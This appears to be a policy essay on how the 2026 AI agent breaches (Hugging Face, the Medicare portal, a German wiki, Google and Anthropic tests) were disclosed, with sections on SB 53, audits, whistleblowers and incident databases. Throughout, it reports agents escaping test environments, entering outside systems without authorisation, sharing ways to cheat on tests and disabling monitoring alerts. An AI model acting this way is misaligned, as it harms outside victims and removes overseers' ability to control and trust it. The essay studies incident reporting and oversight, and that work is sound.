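In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company did not appear to have put them in place. The group could make this allegation because the framework is public, but it could not inspect OpenAI's systems to check for the safeguards, as an auditor might have done.

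California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required leading developers to undergo a third-party audit every year. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would also have covered the July breach. He is defending his own bill, but yearly audits might at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to examine its test environments.

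Several newer measures deal with audits:

- Illinois SB 315 will require large developers to commission compliance audits from 2028. The developer hires the auditor.
- California's SB 813 sets standards for outside evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. Standards and a registry can keep unqualified firms out, but they do not by themselves make a developer hire anyone.
- The European code commits its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no suitable evaluator is available. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the AI Office receives any available report.
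- Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes, and no regulator has a legal right to the auditor's report.

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the accord's approach as industry self-regulation. It also mentions a California law, SB 1119, that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. But Newsom vetoed the bill that would have required audits of the most capable models.

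As far as their published terms show, none of these measures has a regulator assign the auditor. In Gujarat, that was part of the reform that made audit reports more truthful. Of these measures, the European code does the most to prevent a company from keeping an unwelcome report to itself.

### Protection for employees, and reports from the public

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations, and from using contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

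The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who came across the same evidence while repairing a server might not. Late amendments narrowed eligibility in this way, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

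SB 53's special protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover an employee who takes a concern only to a journalist or an external evaluator. It also leaves out disclosures to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports. The exclusion of evaluators is relevant to the dismissals at OpenAI, where two researchers believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

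An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong position in court. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

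European law protects more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act, and the directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

Members of the public can file incident reports in California, and will be able to in New York. But California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and only "may" review reports from anyone else. A victim such as Hugging Face would also struggle to complete the form, because the victim has to state why the incident qualifies. For the fourth kind of incident, the victim would need to know how the model deceived its own developer.

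People who file reports cannot seek penalties themselves. Only the attorney general can do so under SB 53, and IRMI notes that New York's law also gives private individuals no right to sue.

### What regulators have learned so far

California does not have to publish anything under the scheme until its first yearly incident report is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover later disclosures about agents from Anthropic and Meta that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

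Even the yearly report may reveal little, because it will contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents the agency has reviewed. There are only a few large developers, so if the agency reviews two incidents in a year, it will have to describe them vaguely to avoid identifying the companies.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the schedule as every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable one. Since the July breach began with an internal test, these summaries could be more useful than the incident reports. However, developers write the summaries themselves, and their usefulness depends on the quality of the underlying assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company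 has a reason to skip or weaken its risk assessments if they trigger reporting and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

California has learned much more through an ordinary investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened one in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under public nuisance and unfair competition laws that long predate SB 53. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them at most. But the larger figure may include minor episodes that OpenAI did not think worth announcing. An incident is also not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations.

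The complaint also says that on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped during training, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. It refers to OpenAI's report in early October that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents actually did this by deceptive means, it would fit SB 53's fourth kind of incident better than the Hugging Face breach does, because it happened outside any evaluation. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records law, so readers cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one about it.

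Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that Bonta complained that OpenAI failed to give him detailed information on dozens of incidents. OpenAI replied that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour and continues to share information with his office. In a statement to CBS News for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company also objected that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

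Other authorities have asked for information with less visible success. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a notice from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. The notice says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but the company was testing it internally, so even officials' accounts of the breach need checking. Members of Congress have demanded key records "to little avail", Mission Local reports.

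The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider that fails to cooperate. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to demand more than the company chose to provide.

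### Should the reports be public?

California's legislators justified the secrecy by finding that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some details. A public report on the July breach that described an unrepaired software flaw would have helped other attackers. Companies may also write more frankly if competitors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers won't read their reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a company does not suffer for searching thoroughly for its own problems.

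If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI told California's investigators about far more incidents than it told the public, which offers some support for the argument about candour. But the state then put the number in a lawsuit, and developers' lawyers may now advise giving the next investigator as little as the law allows. A regulator that wants frank reports about near misses may have to keep them separate from the office that prosecutes. New York's final law goes some way towards this because developers will send their safety reports to the Department of Financial Services instead of the attorney general, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The attorney general still enforces the law, however.

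Confidential reports are of little use if the agency that holds them lacks the expertise to assess them. SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not list the summaries about internal use among the documents they can pass on, and it allows only staff with a specific need to see them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of unreleased models may be the best source of information on national security risks. The federal government would be better placed than an emergency services agency to act on them.

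Confidential reporting also prevents outside experts from noticing what a report leaves out. After the July breach became public, academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers asked what instructions the agents had received, how hard the test environment was to escape, and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings. If the breach had only been reported confidentially, with the four items that SB 53 requires, few people would have known to ask these questions, and the report would not have answered them.

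This drawback is larger when a law is meant to inform later policy. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a law of this kind, which lets companies design their own safety practices while generating evidence about the risks. The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the system well but have a stake in it. Legislators can use evidence they receive in confidence, but voters and researchers cannot check whether it supports the law that follows.

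A working exploit or a customer's data should stay confidential, but the date of an incident, the developer's name, the type of failure and the number of similar cases rarely help an attacker. Where a fuller report would interfere with the response to an incident, Arnold and Llerena propose that the company submit a simple notice first and the details once the incident is under control. A regulator could publish the notice promptly and add a redacted account of the causes after the repair. Companies would still object to the embarrassment, but requiring all of them to publish would at least answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

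## Who brings incidents to light first, and how long does it take?

The first public accounts of the 2026 incidents came from a victim, a prime minister, news organisations and some of the developers. The public learned almost nothing about the incidents from confidential reports to regulators. In seven of the main cases, AI agents took unauthorised actions on outside systems. The delays below run from the start of each event to the first public account, and are given as ranges where only the month of the event is public.

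| Incident | Event | When the developer knew | First public account | When victims or authorities knew | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July; date of its report to police unknown | 5 |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, 24 September | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | 97 |
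| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Unknown | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | A moderator was deleting pages in June; date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission unknown | 96–126 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By late July | Anthropic, 30 July | Unknown | 91–120 |
| Meta's case | Unknown | By late July | Meta, August | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Wall Street Journal, 18 September | Google told both; dates unknown | 110–140 |
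| UK AISI's test runs | Unknown | Unknown | August; unclear whether UK AISI or the developers spoke first | Unknown | Unknown |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved Irregular, a firm that runs hacking tests for developers. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying it notified all "relevant labs" in late July.

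### What victims can detect

Hugging Face is the only victim here known to have found an intrusion and announced it. Its case became public within five days, while every other case with a known start took about three months or longer. But Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in. Only OpenAI had the records needed to work that out, and it identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

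Other victims noticed less. The wiki's moderator deleted unwanted pages, but no account suggests that the moderator traced them to OpenAI. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, learned of its breach from OpenAI.

The Hugging Face announcement also led to the discovery of other cases. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Irregular alerted Google after the attack became public, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

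Anthropic, Meta and Google heard from Irregular at about the same time. Anthropic published its account by the end of July, Meta disclosed its case in August, and Google said nothing in public for at least seven weeks.

### How journalists prompted Google and OpenAI

Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google and Irregular already knew of the break-ins but had not told the public before the newspaper reported them.

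The Tribune reports that Google argued the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini did no damage and disconnected once it recognised real companies. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws, but these three companies had not invited anyone to try. Google also says it informed the three companies and federal authorities, who most needed to know, so not disclosing the incidents publicly probably did the victims little harm. It did mislead anyone comparing developers, because until September Google was one of the few that had not disclosed a breach of this kind, and its agents could easily have seemed better contained than its rivals'.

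The coverage depends heavily on Google's account. In *Another 'rogue' AI incident?*, Jha reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the three websites were within the scope of the test. Google declined to name the victims or the version of Gemini, so outsiders cannot easily check her claim. Sabin states as fact that the model stopped when it realised it had reached real companies, while ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) more carefully attributes the claim to Google. Outlets also introduce errors as they rewrite one another's stories. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* calls the victims AI companies, which the other accounts do not support. These articles all draw on one newspaper report and statements from two companies, so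 their agreement adds little evidence.

Reuters had prompted a similar confirmation two weeks earlier, when it reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" only afterwards. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The industry does lack such a standard, but OpenAI did not need one to answer a direct question. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

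### The Medicare portal

The most complete timeline is of the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, without the safeguards that public models usually have, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

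OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach and 83 days after the breach itself. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives 84 days, probably because it combines the US date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

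OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Albanese announced it on 24 September. The government's handling therefore accounts for two weeks of the 97-day delay. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready, so a victim can have its own reasons to control when the news comes out.

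OpenAI disclosed more in a private email to Services Australia than in its public account. Novaknown reports that Albanese alleged the agent had written files to an internal server, and that OpenAI's public account did not corroborate this. That account mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model had created "a small test file on the server" and read it back, and had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. ABC News later obtained the email. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

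OpenAI had apologised publicly by 29 September. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry on AI. Sam Altman had declined to appear. At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised again and said the company's response "was not good enough".

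Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to wanting to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. The company said it had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". Its reason for waiting is plausible, since early accounts of a breach are often wrong. But the email described a flaw that other attackers could have used, and Services Australia could not start repairing it until OpenAI wrote.

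Kwon also agreed with the suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. This is convenient for OpenAI because it presents the company as the party that came forward, but it also fits the timeline. Services Australia began investigating only after it read the email.

The hearing also revealed that OpenAI had found its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The company is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using its own AI models and around 7,000 specialised chips. Journalists and victims could not carry out such a search, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the models have missed.

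Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how many records Anthropic searched and how carefully. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### What employees know, and why they speak

Employees may know when managers learned of an incident, which questions managers chose not to pursue, and whether anyone had given a warning. None of this would appear in a victim's logs. It may not appear in the developer's written records either, if people settled the matter in conversation.

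An employee's view of a large company is still partial. An engineer may know that managers rejected a wider investigation without knowing why. People who work on safety may overrate a problem they have spent months studying, and someone who helped run a failed test may want to shift the blame. Employees may also hold shares in the company, want a job at a rival, or resent a manager. Confidentiality rules often prevent them from publishing documents that would support their account. But employees can lose their jobs for speaking out, which makes frivolous accusations less likely.

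Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR reviewed the attack.

The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's statement that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

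Neither man thinks his outside contacts were the whole reason. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that the three were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next".

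OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI claims its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The company denied that the dismissals were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

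These accounts conflict over motive, but perhaps less over what happened. OpenAI did not specifically deny that messages to METR were part of its case. Korbak could regard those messages as ordinary cooperation while the company regards them as mishandled information. Whether he went too far depends on what he sent and what OpenAI had authorised him to send. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy but leaves its accusation without public evidence. METR knows what the two men sent it, but not what else OpenAI's investigation found.

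Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. According to thezvi, OpenAI did sign its November agreement with METR, but the agreement didn't cover the analysis of internal incidents that METR had requested.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is correct. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, CNBC reported. His account is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. Still, if OpenAI did not tell the three which messages broke its rules, their colleagues cannot be sure what the rules forbid. The company had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, and the nature of the information was unclear then too, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

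### How to judge unnamed sources

Given these risks, many employees will speak only if a journalist withholds their names. Readers then cannot assess a source's position or motives, so they have to judge each claim by the other evidence for it. The Reuters report on the German wiki, which appears in full in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, contains some claims that are much better supported than others.

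It is well established that AI agents used the wiki. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found more than 15,000 edits by agents there. About half of the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Others could examine this evidence, and OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

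Two unnamed people added that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, which is likely but less certain. The researchers linked visits to the site with OpenAI employees, and Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits. The European Commission also confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it had found out.

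Four people told Reuters that efforts to widen OpenAI's internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. This claim has the most unnamed sources and the least other support. OpenAI's spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Four sources are better than one, but they may all have attended the same meeting or heard about it from the same colleague. A lawyer may also recommend a narrow investigation out of caution, and an investigator may see that as obstruction. Without a document or a named witness, readers have good reason to treat the claim as unresolved.

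It also helps to compare what a company denies with what its accusers allege. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but this did not address the claim that officials had known about the wiki for weeks. The company had one fair complaint about its first response, which was that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it read the findings before publication.

A claim can grow stronger as other outlets retell it. Nolan describes the unnamed sources as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. NDTV's version of the Reuters story calls them only "people familiar with the matter" and doesn't mention pressure from executives. Reuters may have added the claim of pressure in a later version, or it may have been added in the retelling, so it is safer to rely on the wording closest to the original reporting.

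A single unnamed source deserves more caution, especially if several parties would benefit from the story. Sabin quotes one person as saying that Irregular and the developers were not fully aligned on test procedures and safeguards. That remark shifts some of the blame to the developers if the person works for Irregular, or to Irregular if the person works for a developer.

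## Which incidents do public databases miss?

Public incident databases take most of their cases from the news, so they usually miss incidents that no journalist covers. The databases hold thousands of entries, and people can cite the totals to argue that AI is becoming more or less dangerous. Whether a total supports either claim depends on how the database finds its cases and what it counts as one case.

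### How the databases collect and count

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors decide whether to accept it and group all reports of one event under one number. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's short definition of an incident: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." A report about a risk that has not yet led to an event does not meet this definition, and within two years a backlog of these "issues" had built up. The paper also proposes a category of "variants" for systems that produce many similar incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, its rules for accepting cases grow over time, partly because experts disagree about what counts as AI.

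The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies almost entirely on software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 events a day involve AI. One language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could occur. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary from three articles and checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

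The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. This limit works better for a car crash than for a story like the Medicare breach, which could end up as several entries because new facts kept emerging for two months.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes public submissions, which editors review. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies a language model to reports from the AI Incident Database, its only source of cases, and labels each incident by type of harm, type of risk and severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to see whether software can label incidents consistently. MIT advises readers to treat the tracker's trends as indicative and to check them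 by other means.

| Database | Source of cases | Who admits or labels them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports that the public and editors submit | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1618 (end of July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News articles that software collects | Language models | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (early December 2026) |
| AIAAIC repository | News and trade media, with public submissions | Human editors | More than 850 entries (2022) |
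| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model | No separate cases |

The first figure, from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), is the highest incident number in use, which may differ slightly from the number of incidents. The second is the OECD's own running total. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) gives the figure for AIAAIC.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has about twelve times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but it has not found twelve times as much harm, because each entry adds one to the total regardless of what it describes. In late November 2026, it included one entry for more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, one for a bank's forecast of job losses, and one for a warning by the Pope about military AI. The summary of the South Korean entry dates the breaches to 2023, which is probably an error by the model that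 generated the summary.

Human editors also have difficulty deciding what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, number 1236, for an investment fraud that began around 2020 and has operated in many countries. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. An editor could reasonably record those images as one incident or as thousands.

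The OECD's published method uses OpenAI's models, and the AI Incident Database describes an MIT tool that uses Anthropic's Claude. A developer's model may therefore influence how a database records that developer's own incidents. It would be worth testing for bias by giving the same cases to a rival's model, though the use of these models is not itself evidence of bias.

### Five ways to drop out of the record

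Before an incident reaches a database, someone has to notice it and recognise that AI was involved. Someone then has to disclose it, a journalist has to cover it, and an editor or a program has to accept it. Losses compound across these five stages, so if half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, only about 3% of all incidents would end up on record.

Harms that build up slowly, or that the victim cannot see, often go unnoticed. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may see only an ordinary rejection. Simon Mylius, a researcher who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that the erosion of privacy and rights is less obvious in any single incident but adds up to significant harm. An agent that copies data without breaking anything can also escape notice, as one did at the Medicare portal.

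Other victims notice the harm but don't realize that AI was involved. The moderator of the German wiki deleted unwanted pages, apparently without connecting them to OpenAI's agents. A family that loses money to a caller with a cloned voice may report an ordinary fraud. Even when people know that AI was involved, they often can't tell whose it was. More than a third of the AI Incident Database's cases since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told him that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the reports name Meta but not the tool that the scammers used. Companies whose tools make convincing fakes are therefore probably under-represented.

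Databases can also wrongly attribute events to AI. The OECD's monitor classed the software company SAP's plan to lay off at least 10,000 people as an AI incident. SAP was restructuring around AI, but a company may have several reasons to cut jobs and may find AI the easiest one to mention.

Developers often don't disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. The OECD's *AI Incidents* says that many incidents never become public. Legal reporting duties help only a little, because they cover only the most serious events and most of the reports are confidential. Late disclosure also distorts yearly totals, because a database can't record an event until it is public.

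Journalists prefer surprising or controversial cases, so they are less likely to report the tenth harm of a given type than the first. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that almost all reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. The database is therefore likely to miss harm in a country whose press writes in another language unless English-language media also cover it.

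Most incidents that the press reports still never get into that database, because nobody submits them. Most submitters have sent in one report, but a few people, mostly current or former editors, have each sent in hundreds. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific submitter said they stopped searching for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. Some subjects may look common because a few people took an interest in them. For example, the database has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a gunfire-locating system, and a small team of editors submitted many of those reports.

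The editors' capacity also affects apparent trends. In a student project, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that the AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022 and attributed this to a limitation in data collection, not to a real decline. Booth reports that malicious uses of AI have grown eightfold since 2022, based on a classification of the same database. Unless editors have since filled the gap, that comparison starts from an artificially low year. Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise.

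### What the press covers in different places

Press attention varies by country as well as by subject. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI, and to sort the 36,793 effects in them into seven categories of risk. On a sample of 300 effects, its classifications closely matched the researchers' own.

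The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered three of the categories. An article can appear in more than one.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
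| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, got the least coverage, at about 9% of articles.

Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 American outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% from left-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones. The same category often covered different complaints. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots they considered biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error and about mortgage algorithms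 that discriminated against applicants of colour.

The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. They also measured coverage of risks, which includes speculation, so the study can't show how many actual incidents each country's press ignored. South African papers may write more about economic harm because South Africa has more of it. Differences in actual harm are a weaker explanation for the political comparison, because those outlets all reported from the same country. A database that drew mainly on one side of the American press would probably record a different set of harms.

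OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the OECD monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage and some a shrinking share, while coverage of others comes and goes. A shrinking share does not mean fewer cases. If reports on a theme rose from 50 out of 500 to 80 out of 1,000, its share would fall from 10% to 8% even though the number of reports rose by more than half.

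### Harms that are on record but hard to find

Even when a database includes a harm, the record is of little use to a legislator who cannot find it. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested this by searching two databases for harm to workers. The OECD monitor returned 600 incidents in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, with 6,744 news reports. Its software applied the label "workers" both to people whose jobs AI might replace and to engineers under pressure to build AI systems. About 35% of the 600 were future threats rather than events, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole.

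The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 3,545 reports with terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". He read the results and judged that 57 incidents involved harm to labour. "Scheduling" matched only six incidents, all of them relevant, while "compensation" matched 33, of which 11 were relevant. A researcher who used one obvious search term would have missed most of the 57.

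Ledford also warns that the press may over-represent some industries. The Hollywood strikes, which were partly about AI, received heavy coverage regardless of how exposed actors and writers were compared with other workers. His totals for the two databases are not comparable, because the searches covered different periods and places and the databases have different criteria for inclusion. His selection also depends on one person's judgement of what counts as a labour harm.

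Public databases also often lack a response from whoever was responsible for the incident. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. Its editors had begun tagging official responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but only five reports were official, voluntary responses from a developer or from the organisation using the system. None of the five had enough technical detail for others to learn much.

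Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and used the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Both the developer and the user were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a tagged response. Most of these cases involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents and politicians. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated, the parents' campaign led to promises of new state legislation. The data include very few responses to cases in which governments had harmed the public, even where police had arrested innocent people.

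These patterns are tentative because they come from only 48 incidents, but they show why a long file of news reports may document public anger in detail and still contain very little about what caused the incident.

### Why a count cannot rank developers

Suppose two developers' models get equal use. Developer A has 100 incidents in a year, notices 60% of them and discloses half of those it notices. Developer B has 300, notices 10% of them and discloses a fifth of those it notices.

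| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Noticed | 60 | 30 |
| Disclosed | 30 | 6 |

A database that records every disclosure will show 30 incidents for developer A and 6 for developer B. Developer A will look five times worse, although it had a third as many incidents as B.

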